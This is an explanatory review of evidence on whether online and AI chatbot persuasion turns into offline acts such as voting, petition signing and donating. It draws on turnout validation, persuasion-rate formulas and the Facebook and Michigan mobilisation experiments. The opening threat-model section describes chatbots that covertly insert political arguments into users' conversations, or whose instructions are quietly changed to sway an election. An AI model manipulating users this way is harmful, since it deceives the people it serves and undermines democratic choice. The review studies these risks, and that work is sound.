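# Does online persuasion lead to offline action, and what does the answer imply for AI influence threats?

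## What counts as influence on behaviour, and how it is measured

Online persuasion is the attempt to change what people think or do through messages on the internet, such as advertisements, posts, videos and, in recent years, conversations with chatbots. Two 2026 experiments on persuasion by artificial intelligence (AI) produced results that look hard to reconcile. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, found that a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI model made UK adults 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found that a chatbot that covertly added arguments to its users' everyday conversations for two months moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure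 of how widely answers spread), about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive chat.

Both findings can be true because Hackenburg and colleagues measured an action among people they paid to hold the conversation, while Velez and colleagues measured opinions among people who chose their own topics. Four in ten of the people in the Velez study never encountered the argument.

The fear behind this research is that AI could change what large numbers of people do. A hostile foreign actor might use language models to produce enough personalised political content to cause civil unrest, or a company with a popular chatbot might quietly change the chatbot's instructions to swing an election. In each case, the harm comes when people vote differently, stay at home, march, give money or attack someone. Published threat models (accounts of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and how large it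 could be) therefore have to assume some link between messages and acts, but most experiments on AI persuasion have measured only what people say they think.

### Attitudes, intentions and acts

An attitude is a person's stated evaluation of a policy, a candidate or a group, usually given on a survey scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". An intention is a person's statement that they will do something, such as vote. Behaviour is an act that someone other than the actor can observe, such as a vote in the official turnout record, a signature on a petition or a donation. Because the ballot is secret, American records show whether a person voted but not for whom, so researchers can observe the choice of candidate only in the totals for a town or a precinct.

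A person's later claim to have voted should be treated as a survey answer. *Validating Self-Reported Turnout by Linking Public Opinion Surveys with Administrative Records* (Enamorado and Imai, 2020) matched two large American election surveys to a national voter file of more than 180 million records. Actual turnout in the 2016 presidential election was 58.8 percent, but 76.0 percent of people in one survey and 83.8 percent in the other said they had voted. Of the respondents listed as nonvoters in the file, 30 to 40 percent claimed to have voted, and educated people interested in politics were more likely to do so. Pew Research Center found a smaller gap among registered voters in the 2014 midterm elections, where 75 percent said they had voted and 63 percent had a record of voting. Almost all the errors were false claims of having voted, since only 2 percent of those who said they had not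 voted had a record of voting.

Scholars disagree about why surveys show higher turnout than official figures. Some blame poor government records, or say that people who answer surveys are also more likely to vote. Enamorado and Imai attribute most of the gap to false claims. Holbrook and Krosnick, in *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, found that claimed turnout fell when people in a telephone survey could report secretly whether they had voted, which suggests that embarrassment is one reason for false claims. This is a bigger problem for persuasion research than uniform exaggeration would be. A message about the duty to vote may make people more ashamed to admit that they stayed at home, which would raise claimed turnout even if no more people voted.

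The same extra act can also result from persuasion, which changes what someone thinks or prefers, or from mobilisation, which gets someone who already agrees to act. In a two-party election, a Democrat who switches to the Republican candidate shifts the margin by two votes, while a conservative who would otherwise have stayed at home shifts it by one. DellaVigna and Kaplan's 2007 study, *The Fox News Effect*, found signs that the arrival of the conservative cable channel mobilised American voters. Turnout rose, particularly in the more Democratic districts. Economists tend to call both effects persuasion. In *Persuasion*, a 2009 survey of the evidence, DellaVigna and Gentzkow count a reminder to vote as persuasion if it changes what the receiver does.

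### The path as a product

An effect can die at any of several points between a message and an act. A simple product keeps them apart:

extra acts = N × r × Δ × d × (1 + s)

- N is the number of people whom the persuader targets.
- r is the share of them who engage with the message. Exposure means this actual contact, as opposed to being on the list of targets.
- Δ is the change in the probability of acting among those who engage.
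- d is the share of that change still left when the moment to act comes.
- s is the number of further acts by other people for each act that the message caused directly.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, supply numbers for most of these. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw one, 73 made at least two statements in the conversation, so r was about 0.9 percent. In a separate survey experiment, a chat about immigration raised support for a tuition policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained a month later, so Δ was 0.13 and d a little under 0.4. Applied to 130 million American adults, with no spillover to others, these figures give roughly 57,000 votes, or one for every 2,300 people targeted. This estimate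 is generous because the experiment measured stated support for a policy, while the calculation counts each new supporter as a vote. It also assumes that strangers on Facebook respond as strongly as paid participants.

Better models raise Δ. The chatbots in the 2025 study were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, and Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that newer chatbots are more persuasive than the advertisements. But doubling Δ in the example adds 57,000 votes, while raising r to 10 percent adds almost 600,000. Ben Tappin argues that exposure generally matters more in a December 2025 essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but a very persuasive message is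 rarely even tens of times more persuasive than an average one.

The value of d depends on the act. When someone signs a petition at the end of a chat, the effect has had no time to fade, so d is close to 1. The effect of a September message on a November vote has weeks to fade. Repetition may offset some of the fading. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) observe in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers and pundits have generally assumed that the effects of partisan media decay quickly after one exposure and accumulate over several. For a long campaign, then, one cannot simply multiply the Δ and d of a single message by the number of messages.

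The last term covers whole chains of acts. If every act prompts, on average, half an act by somebody else, and those acts prompt others at the same rate, each original act leads to one further act in total, and s is 1. s can also be negative, if a visible campaign provokes opponents or leads supporters to think that others will do the work.

The terms may depend on each other, so values from different studies can't simply be multiplied together. The people who willingly discuss politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change, so multiplying an r from one group by a Δ from another can give a badly wrong answer. The persuader's efforts also link r and Δ. A chatbot that brings up politics at every opportunity raises r, but its users may notice, trust it less and leave, which lowers Δ and eventually r as well.

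### The persuasion rate

Studies of television, canvassing and newspapers report their effects in many different units. To compare them, DellaVigna and Kaplan introduced the persuasion rate: the percentage of people who change their behaviour, among those who receive a message and would not have acted anyway. With a treatment group T and a control group C, the formula is

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / (eT − eC) × 1 / (1 − y0)

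where yT and yC are the shares of each group who perform the act, eT and eC are the shares who receive the message, and y0 is the share who would act if there were no message. Researchers seldom observe y0 and usually put yC in its place.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow give an example in which mailers raise turnout by only 1 percentage point. If 10 percent of the treatment group received a mailer, and 80 percent of people would have voted regardless, then the persuasion rate is f = 100 × 0.01 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50 percent. In the terms of the product, r is 0.1, and Δ is the persuasion rate times the share not yet acting, 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The same mailing therefore has a persuasion rate of 50 percent and produces one extra vote per hundred people targeted. Quoting the rate alone as a measure of how dangerous a message is leaves out how few people it reached and how few of them were not already going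 to act.

The persuasion rate also depends heavily on who counts as having received the message. DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that Fox News raised the Republican vote share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the towns whose cable systems carried it. When they counted everyone who recalled watching the channel in the past week as a viewer, the persuasion rate was 3 to 8 percent. When they counted only people whose diaries showed at least one full half-hour of viewing, the same effect on votes implied a rate of 11 to 28 percent. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of blame in political rhetoric and its effect on donations, has the same problem because nobody knows how many people the rhetoric reached. The persuasion rate is 0.94 percent if it reached everyone and about 9.45 percent if it reached one person in ten.

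Jun and Lee (2018) showed in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* that f does not in general equal the persuasion rate of any actual population, because its first fraction describes the people whose exposure the treatment changed, while its second uses the share of nonactors in the whole population. Suppose the mailers in the example had reached habitual voters, 90 percent of whom would have voted anyway. A gain of 10 points among them would mean that the mailers had persuaded every remaining nonvoter. If the mailers had reached people 50 percent of whom would have voted anyway, the same gain would mean that they had persuaded one in five of the remaining nonvoters. The formula gives 50 percent in both cases, and with other inputs it can exceed 100 percent. According to the abstract of the paper's journal version, the usual measure often overstates the true rate.

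If the message puts nobody off acting, the data give a lower bound on the persuasion rate for the population. This is the effect of assignment divided by the share of the control group who did not act. For the mailers it is 1/20, or 5 percent. The gap between 5 and 50 percent is a reason to be careful when comparing persuasion rates across studies.

For threats at scale, the average effect is often more useful than the persuasion rate. According to *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024), the average effect measures how many people a message persuades, while the persuasion rate measures how well it works on those who could still be persuaded.

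### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised field experiment, researchers randomly choose who gets a message in everyday life and then record what both groups do. Before a 1998 congressional election in New Haven, Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned households to door-to-door canvassing. Turnout was 47.2 percent in the group assigned to canvassing and 44.8 percent in the group that was not. The difference of 2.4 points is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment whether or not one receives it. Canvassers reached only 27 percent of the households, so the effect on the people they spoke to was closer to 9 points, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at 15.6 percent. All three numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The intent-to-treat effect already includes the contact rate, r, so it measures the extra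 turnout a campaign gets for its money.

Chance can't explain a large gap between the treated and control groups in an experiment, or even a small gap if there are enough people, but that can take a great many. In an experiment with more than a million and a half Yahoo users, people assigned to see a retailer's advertisements bought 3 percent more than the control group, yet the difference was not statistically significant. Only 64 percent of the assigned group had seen an advertisement. A field experiment is also weak evidence about other elections or other countries, and if treated people talk to their friends in the control group, the comparison understates the effect.

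A survey experiment also randomises, but researchers pay the participants to read, watch or chat, and usually question them minutes later. This gives a clean estimate of Δ, most often for an attitude, but it sets r to 1 by design and leaves little time for d to fall. Payment probably inflates Δ as well, because paid participants pay closer attention. Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey experiment's effect would survive if the same video ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers could not skip. The median guess was 14 percent, with a range of 1 to 60 percent. These are opinions, and only about videos, but they show how much smaller specialists expect effects to be outside survey experiments. Survey experiments may also understate influence, because a survey chat is a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Velez and colleagues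 point out that a chatbot people already trust could return to a subject for weeks.

When researchers can't randomise who sees a message, they look for a natural experiment, in which an accident of history or technology makes exposure vary almost at random. Many use an instrumental variable, a factor that changes exposure to the message but affects the outcome in no other way. DellaVigna and Kaplan used local cable systems, which added Fox News in different years, even in neighbouring towns. After adjusting for a set of local characteristics, the timing had little to do with the towns' politics. They compared changes in the vote across 9,256 towns. They also checked the towns that had Fox News by 2000 and found that these had not already been moving towards the Republicans between 1992 and 1996, before they got the channel. Such checks make the assumption more believable but don't prove it.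 The estimate also covers only people whose viewing depended on cable, which excludes devoted viewers who would have bought a satellite dish and people who would never have watched.

An outage study uses an interruption, such as a failure that takes a social network offline in some places for a few hours, and compares what people do there with what people do elsewhere or at other times. The main advantage is that researchers can study protests and assaults in the public record, which they could not ethically set out to cause. The outage has to be accidental, because if a government cuts the connection when it expects a riot, the riot and the outage share a cause. An outage also removes arguments, news, private messages and practical details of where to meet all at once. If protests fall while a network is down, the network was contributing to them, but researchers cannot tell from the fall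 alone whether it was persuading people to protest or helping those who had already decided to.

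## Why attitudes and actions come apart

Psychologists have long doubted that people's stated attitudes reliably predict what they do. In 1934 the sociologist Richard LaPiere published an account of touring the United States with a Chinese couple. Prejudice against Asians was common at the time, yet only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited refused to serve them. Six months after the visits, LaPiere wrote to all of these businesses to ask whether they would take Chinese guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92 percent) said no.

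Dockery and Bedeian (1989) argue in *Attitudes versus actions* that later writers misread LaPiere's study when they commonly cited it as proof that attitudes do not guide behaviour. LaPiere saw an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way, and he was criticising the questionnaire for failing to measure that tendency. The comparison between the letter replies and the clerks' decisions is also loose, because the person who answered the letter was not necessarily the person who had stood at the desk. The letter also asked about Chinese guests in general, whereas the clerk had to decide about one particular couple travelling with a white academic.

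Other researchers found similar gaps. Kruglanski and colleagues describe a study in which Linn asked white women whether, hypothetically, they would pose with a black man for a widely circulated photograph. Later the women received what looked like a real request to do so, for a racial integration programme. The two answers did not match for 59 percent of the women, and the gap was widest among those who had earlier expressed more positive attitudes. In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed many such studies. *The Relationship Between Attitudes and Behaviors* (Frymier and Nadler, 2017) quotes his conclusion that attitudes were much more likely to be "unrelated or only slightly related to overt behaviors" than closely related to them.

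In the most influential reply, *Attitude-Behavior Relations* (1977), Ajzen and Fishbein pointed out that an act has a target, an action, a context and a time, and that researchers had often compared an attitude with an act that differed from it on several of these. For example, a question about the environment has a target but no action, while a question about recycling household waste has both. Reviewing the published research, they found strong relations only where the attitude and the act matched in at least target and action. General attitudes predict a person's behavior across many situations better than they predict a single act. A person's view of climate policy may therefore predict several years of votes, purchases and donations fairly well, but not whether that person will attend a march on Saturday.

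Most AI persuasion experiments measure support for a policy, which is a general attitude. In petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with the effects on signing petitions.

Current averages show a stronger link between attitudes and behaviour than Wicker concluded. *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.30 between attitudes and later behaviour across 426 studies, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one, and a correlation of 0.42 for intentions. Both fall by about half, to 0.14 and 0.22, after adjustment for what people were already doing, so part of the correlation for attitudes arises because people approve of their own habits. Stability also makes a large difference. In one study, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions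 held steady and 0.27 among people whose intentions wavered. An intention that someone formed ten minutes ago, in a chat with a stranger's chatbot, is too new to show whether it will hold steady.

### Experiments that changed intentions

Behaviour can shape attitudes, so a correlation between the two does not show that changing an attitude will change behaviour. Financial knowledge correlates at 0.29 with sensible financial behaviour, but at only 0.09 when researchers measure the behaviour after the knowledge, according to *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024). This is probably because handling money teaches people about it. Leon Festinger (1964) accepted that attitudes and behaviour were related, but complained that hardly anyone had shown a change of opinion leading to a change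 in behaviour.

Four decades later, *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment, significantly strengthened their intentions, and then measured their behaviour. On average, the treatments changed intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If half of a group would have acted anyway, and if inclinations to act follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, an effect of 0.36 would raise the share who act from 50 to about 64 percent. The effect on behaviour was therefore substantial, but only a little more than half the size of the effect on intentions.

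The drop from 0.66 for intentions to 0.36 for behaviour probably exaggerates how much of the effect is lost. Webb and Sheeran selected only experiments with a significant effect on intentions, and luck helps an experiment pass that test, so 0.66 is likely too high. On the other hand, some of the 0.36 did not come through intentions. Conner and Norman note that another 15 experiments in the review barely changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20. In a crude comparison, the first set changed intentions by 0.59 more than the second set did, but behaviour by only 0.16 more.

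Other reviews that Conner and Norman summarise found very different ratios between changes in attitudes or intentions and changes in behaviour. In 11 experiments on exercise, treatments changed intentions by 0.45 but physical activity by only 0.15. In 87 interventions that successfully changed attitudes, attitudes changed by an average of 0.47 and behaviour by 0.38. A 2021 review of 317 studies by O'Keefe found effects of similar size on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. We therefore can't estimate the number of acts by applying a standard discount to a survey result.

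Webb and Sheeran found that stronger intentions changed behaviour more when people had real control over it, and less when they performed it often in familiar surroundings, where habit tends to take over. The effects were also larger in studies that followed people for less than about 12 weeks. They were typically larger on behaviour that researchers measured objectively than on behaviour that participants reported themselves, so dishonest answers don't seem to explain the results.

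Much of this evidence concerns diet, exercise and other health behaviour, and may not apply well to politics. The best evidence that it does comes from a review of 702 studies of messages matched to recipients' motives. The messages had similar effects on attitudes (a correlation of 0.21), intentions (0.19) and observed behaviour (0.18), and the pattern was much the same for political behaviour as for health and shopping.

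### A threshold for acting

A simple model accounts for a good deal of this. Suppose that a person acts when

attitude + social pressure + expected benefit > cost

Attitude here means the satisfaction of doing something one approves of. Social pressure is the approval or shame one expects from others. The expected benefit is what the act could achieve, multiplied by the chance that it makes the difference. The cost includes time, money, effort and risk.

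Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) apply a version of this model to elections in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*. In the traditional "calculus of voting", a citizen votes if pB + D > C, where p is the probability of casting the deciding vote, B is the gain if the preferred side wins, D is the direct benefit of voting and C is the cost. In a large election p is close to zero, so the decision depends mostly on whether D exceeds C. Gerber and colleagues split D into an intrinsic part, the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and an extrinsic part, which grows with the perceived chance that other people will find out whether one voted.

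A person's net inclination is the left side of the inequality minus the right side, and people act when it is above zero. A message that improves everybody's attitude therefore changes the behaviour only of those who were just below zero. People far below zero like the cause more but still don't act, and people already above it would have acted anyway. A campaign can therefore change many minds and produce few acts. A shorter queue or a watching neighbour can also lead people to act without changing their attitudes. LaPiere's hoteliers may be an example of circumstances affecting behaviour in this way. They could refuse Chinese guests by post without consequence, but turning away a couple at the desk meant a scene and a lost sale.

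The number of people just below the line depends on how common the act already is. The table illustrates this, assuming that net inclination follows a normal distribution and that a message raises everyone's by 0.15 standard deviations. The new share of people who act is Φ(Φ⁻¹(old share) + 0.15), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The last column gives the number of people an experiment would need in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the extra acts.

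| Share who act before | Share who act after | Gain | Relative rise | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56.0% | 6.0 pp | 12% | 1,100 |
| 5% | 6.7% | 1.7 pp | 35% | 2,800 |
| 0.01% | 0.018% | 0.008 pp | 79% | 350,000 |

The same message adds hundreds of times more acts when the act is common, but the proportional increase is largest when the act is rare. At the rates in the last row, 1,000 people in a population of ten million would act before the message and about 1,790 after it. Hate crimes and other political violence are rare, so they belong near this row.

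An ordinary survey would miss the extra 790 people. With about 700 respondents in each group, it could detect the change in opinion, which researchers would correctly report as small. But a sample of 2,000 would contain, on average, less than one person who would commit the act, with or without the message. Asking about the act directly would not help much, because few people admit to a crime. And if one respondent in a thousand ticks the wrong box or answers as a joke, false reports will outnumber true ones by ten to one. To detect an effect of this kind, researchers need records that cover whole populations, such as police files.

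The figure of almost 80 percent depends heavily on the assumptions. One is that the distribution is still normal 3.7 standard deviations from the mean, where there are too few people to check. With a logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal but has thicker tails, the relative rise is about 31 percent. A second is that a shift of 0.15 in attitude produces an equal shift in net inclination. If only half of it carries over, which is close to the ratio in Webb and Sheeran's averages, the rise is about 34 percent under the normal distribution. A third is that the message moves everyone equally. People close to violence may have heard the argument many times before, may never see the message, or may be unusually receptive to it. Still, even a 30 percent rise would be serious if the act were an assault, and a survey would be no more likely to detect it than the larger one.

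### What moves people to act

If a person's attitude is only one term in the inequality, a persuader can change what the person does by changing the other terms. The best-known demonstration is an experiment that Gerber and colleagues ran before Michigan's August 2006 primary. They randomly assigned 180,002 households from the state's voter list to five groups: about 20,000 to each of four mailings, and the remaining 100,000 or so to a control group. Each household assigned a mailing received one letter 11 days before the election. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty and vote, but they applied different amounts of pressure. After the election, the researchers checked public records to see who had voted.

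| Letter | What it added to the civic duty appeal | Turnout | Gain over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 29.7% | – |
| Civic Duty | Nothing | 31.5% | 1.8 pp |
| Hawthorne | Notice that researchers would study the household's turnout | 32.2% | 2.5 pp |
| Self | The household's own voting record, with a promise of an update | 34.5% | 4.8 pp |
| Neighbors | The voting records of the household and its neighbours, with a promise of an update | 37.8% | 8.1 pp |

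People who received the Neighbors letter faced the prospect that the people next door would find out whether they had voted, but they got no better argument for voting than those who received the Civic Duty letter. Gerber and colleagues did not survey attitudes, so opinions about voting may have changed too, but that prospect is a much more likely explanation for the extra 6.3 percentage points of turnout than a change of heart about civic duty. A conventional letter usually raises turnout by less than one point. In the threshold model, the Neighbors letter raised net inclination by about 0.22 standard deviations. Each extra vote it produced cost $1.93, compared with roughly $20 for door-to-door canvassing and $35 or more for telephone calls.

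The experiment is also relevant to the assumption that a message moves everyone equally. Gerber and colleagues grouped people by how often they had voted in five earlier elections and found that the letters had about the same effect on the underlying propensity to vote in every group. However, the sample left out anyone who had not voted in the 2004 presidential election, so it provides no evidence about people who hardly ever vote.

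There are limits to how far the result generalises. The Michigan primary was a quiet election with 17.7 percent turnout among registered voters, which left many occasional voters to mobilise. Results from November 2006 suggested that the effect had lasted a few months, but it later faded. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, suggests that the historic presidential contest of 2008 overshadowed it. Many recipients of the Neighbors letter rang the number printed on it and demanded to be left off future lists. Pressure can also backfire. In one older experiment, telling people not to litter led to more littering than telling them nothing. Online persuaders face a further difficulty, because a stranger's message creates this pressure only if the recipient believes that people who matter to them will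 find out whether they acted.

Concrete plans help people follow through after they have decided to act. Psychologists call these plans implementation intentions, and they take an if–then form, such as "if it is Tuesday and I have finished work, I will walk to the polling station on my way home". Prestwich and colleagues (2015) discuss them as a remedy for the gap between intention and behaviour. They do little to change intentions themselves. In a review of 70 interventions that Conner and Norman cite, planning techniques moved intentions by only 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.35 for persuasion. A message that gives only a time, a place and a bus route may therefore look harmless in a persuasion experiment but still lead people who were already sympathetic to act.

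Making a behaviour easier works even without a message. Albarracín and colleagues compared meta-analyses across many kinds of behaviour and ranked interventions by their effects. Among interventions aimed at individuals, those that tried to increase knowledge did worst. Education had a negligible effect on climate-related behaviour (0.09 standard deviations), and neither giving people information about vaccines nor correcting misinformation made them more likely to get vaccinated. Interventions aimed at general attitudes and beliefs did only a little better. Those aimed at attitudes towards the specific behaviour did considerably better, as Ajzen and Fishbein would have expected. Among interventions aimed at people's circumstances, easier access to the behaviour worked best, and material incentives and social support were also among the most effective.

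This ranking describes averages, and easier access helps only if difficulty was what stopped people from acting. Gerber and colleagues note that election-day registration and voting by post, which make voting easier, are thought to raise turnout by about 3 percentage points or less. The Neighbors letter raised turnout by more than that without making voting easier.

### Does token support replace action?

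The internet has made some political acts almost effortless, such as liking a page or joining a group. Critics of "slacktivism" worry that people who do this feel they have done their part and skip the more demanding act they would otherwise have performed. If that were common, a successful online campaign could reduce offline action.

In 2014, Kristofferson, White and Peloza ran experiments on token support, meaning gestures that signal endorsement but provide no money or other tangible help. People who made such a gesture in private later helped more with a more demanding request than people who made it in public. The proposed explanation is that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good to others, while a private one reminds people of their own values, which they then try to live up to. The result suggests that an audience matters, and most online gestures have one. It doesn't show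 that token support replaces action, which would require people who made the public gesture to do less than people who made no gesture.

*The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) examines the complete donation and recruitment records of the Save Darfur "Cause", a Facebook group opposed to the mass killing in western Sudan. Between May 2007 and January 2010, the group gathered 1,174,612 members, who gave $90,776 in total, or about eight cents each. Among those who had been members long enough to judge, 99.76 percent never donated through the group and 72 percent never recruited anyone. By comparison, appeals by post usually get donations from 2 to 8 percent of recipients, and the Save Darfur campaign raised more than $1 million by post in the 2008 fiscal year.

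Lewis and colleagues conclude that Facebook produced an illusion of activism. The records show that membership was a very poor sign of willingness to donate, but they can't establish that joining the group stopped anyone from donating, because there is no comparison with similar people who never joined and because members may have given through channels the data do not cover. The threshold model predicts a low donation rate even if joining never replaces donating. When joining takes one click, a group will fill up with people who are far below the threshold for giving money and would have given nothing if the group had never existed. Comparing the group with appeals sent by post is also a little unfair, since charities choose whom to write to.

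The little activity there was came from very few people. Removing the most influential 1 percent of members, along with everyone they recruited directly or indirectly, would eliminate 63 percent of the membership and 47 percent of the money. The odds of donating were about 3.6 times as high for members who found the group on their own as for those who joined by invitation. Most of the members who found it on their own presumably already cared about Darfur.

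## What online messages and advertising do to voting

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook tried social pressure on nearly every adult American who opened the site, in a much gentler form than the Michigan letters. The results are the best-known evidence that an online message can affect voting as measured by official records.

### Facebook's election-day message

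In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 61 million Facebook users into three groups. About 60 million saw a message at the top of their news feed that encouraged them to vote, linked to a page for finding a polling place, and included an "I Voted" button with a count of the users who had pressed it. The message also showed the profile pictures of up to six friends who had pressed the button. A second group of about 611,000 saw the same message without the pictures, and a control group of about 613,000 saw no message. The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records.

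Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the message with faces than in the control group, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.17. Turnout among people who saw the message without faces was the same as in the control group, but this doesn't prove that information alone does nothing. The standard error of that estimate is 0.28, so the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.55 to +0.55 points. The direct comparison of the two messages is better evidence that the faces raised turnout. That difference was also 0.39 points and is unlikely to be due to chance.

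The faces had a much larger effect on whether people said they had voted than on whether they did. They raised the share who pressed "I Voted" from 17.96 to 20.04 percent, a gain more than five times as large as the gain in recorded votes. Some of the extra people who pressed it had probably voted anyway and became more eager to tell their friends. Counting clicks as votes would therefore have badly overestimated the effect on turnout.

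Bond and colleagues estimate that the message directly produced about 60,000 votes. They multiplied the 0.39-point effect by the number of matched users who saw the message, then scaled up the result because their records covered only about 40 percent of registered voters. They assumed no effect on users they could not match, so the true number may be higher. The standard error alone gives a range of roughly 9,000 to 110,000 votes.

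Bond and colleagues attributed most of the additional votes to the message's effect on close friends of the people who saw it. They ranked friendships by how often the two people interacted on Facebook, and counted those at or above the eightieth percentile as close. The average user had about 10 close friends and 139 others. Each close friend who saw the message made a person 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote, while other friends had no detectable effect. Across the network, this comes to about 282,000 votes. Adding the direct effect brings the total to about 340,000, or 0.14 percent of the voting-age population. In the product from the first section, s (the number of further acts by other people for each direct one) would be almost 5.

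The headline number makes this estimate look much more certain than it is. To see what chance could produce, Bond and colleagues kept the friendship network as it was and repeatedly shuffled who had received the message. In 95 percent of the shuffles, the apparent effect of friends lay between −1.3 and +1.2 percent, compared with the 1.8 percent they observed. That range corresponds to about −200,000 to +190,000 votes. If the real estimate has a similar spread, the plausible range is roughly 90,000 to 480,000 votes. The cutoff for a close friend was also arbitrary, as they acknowledge, and it falls exactly where the effect on voting first appears in their data.

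The effect is also oddly large. A person with ten close friends who all saw the message would be about 2.2 percentage points more likely to vote, nearly six times the effect of seeing it oneself. If the influence passed only through friends whom the message had persuaded to vote, each of those new voters would have had to get about half of their close friends to vote. A more plausible explanation is that the message also prompted people who were going to vote anyway to encourage others to vote, perhaps in person.

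Jones, Bond and colleagues (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017) repeated the experiment on the day of the 2012 presidential election. They expected a smaller effect because more people vote in presidential elections and campaigns send many messages to those who might not. They tested two parts of the message separately, a banner at the top of the page and news feed stories about friends who had voted. Among 15 million users matched to voting records, 74.08 percent of those assigned to both parts voted, compared with 73.91 percent of those assigned to neither.

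That difference of 0.17 points could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for whether each person had voted in 2010, the researchers estimated an effect of 0.24 points, with a 95 percent interval of 0.03 to 0.44. The adjustment is reasonable because past voting predicts future voting, so accounting for it makes the estimate more precise. Still, a result that is significant only after adjustment is weaker confirmation than the word "replication" implies. Facebook also sent some people a phone notification that made them open the app, so Jones and colleagues had to include users who might never have logged in that day, which lowered the estimate. Scaled to those who did log in, the effect was 0.35 points, close to the 2010 result.

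Friends again seemed to affect whether people voted. Under a stricter definition that gave each person about five close friends, each one assigned to the banner raised the person's probability of voting by about 0.10 percentage points, more than would usually arise by chance. Stories in the news feed had no such effect on friends. Jones and colleagues estimate about 90,000 direct votes and 180,000 through friends, so s is 2. Together, the experiments make it likely that a platform can change turnout slightly and that friends add to the effect, but how much they add is very uncertain. A threat model that multiplies every direct effect by five would rely on the higher of two imprecise estimates.

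### Months of campaign advertising

Unlike reminders to vote, campaign advertisements are often meant to make people change sides or to discourage the other side's supporters from voting. Many earlier field experiments had tested these advertisements in small doses, which one pollster compared to checking people's health after they had eaten a single potato chip.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested how sustained exposure to political advertising affected turnout. Acronym, a left-leaning nonprofit, spent $8.9 million over the eight months before the 2020 presidential election on advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five battleground states. It randomly chose a control group of voters who would receive none of the advertisements. The researchers compared turnout among 1,711,547 voters in the treatment group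 and 287,735 in the control group. Facebook could match about 60 percent of the treatment group to accounts, and the advertisements appeared on the average matched person's screen 754 times.

Average turnout changed by −0.06 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of −0.30 to +0.17. This is strong evidence that eight months of advertising did not noticeably change overall turnout in this group. Because 40 percent of the targets were never matched, the effect on those reached could be about 1.7 times the effect on everyone targeted, but that would still be small.

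The average could hide opposite effects on the two sides. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among voters whom a statistical model rated as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those leaning towards Trump. The gap of 0.7 points was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but its confidence interval runs from zero to 1.4. Aggarwal and colleagues originally planned to compare voters by party registration, which was missing for 72 percent of the sample. In December 2020, after seeing early-voting data but before seeing final turnout, they registered the comparison by Trump support. The gap was largest in early voting, at 1.0 point, and they describe that result as exploratory. I would not put much weight on it without a second experiment.

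The *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* correct five details but do not change the article's conclusions. The advertisements reached an audience of 1,993,216 people (the article had added the word "million" after this number), and Acronym's spending on persuasion peaked in February 2020, not July. According to the corrected figures, Acronym accounted for 0.68 percent of all Facebook spending on federal races. The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding one advertiser to a campaign that already had many, and a side that was not otherwise advertising might have gained more.

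Aggarwal and colleagues had data on whether people voted but not on whom they voted for, so their results would not show a Trump leaner switching to Biden. The broadest evidence on vote choice is *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), in which Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Most tested canvassing, telephone calls or post, and only a few tested advertising. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contacting voters long before election day did have an effect when it was measured immediately, but the effect faded. Campaigns also persuaded voters in unusual cases where a candidate held an unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to find voters who would care about it.

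Some online messages have done better in particular circumstances. A researcher interviewed by Northeastern University (2022) tested issue advertisements on Facebook and found that only those about abortion rights affected turnout, and only among women, mostly in competitive congressional districts. The effect may be real, but when a study tests several messages on several groups of voters, one combination will often look successful by chance.

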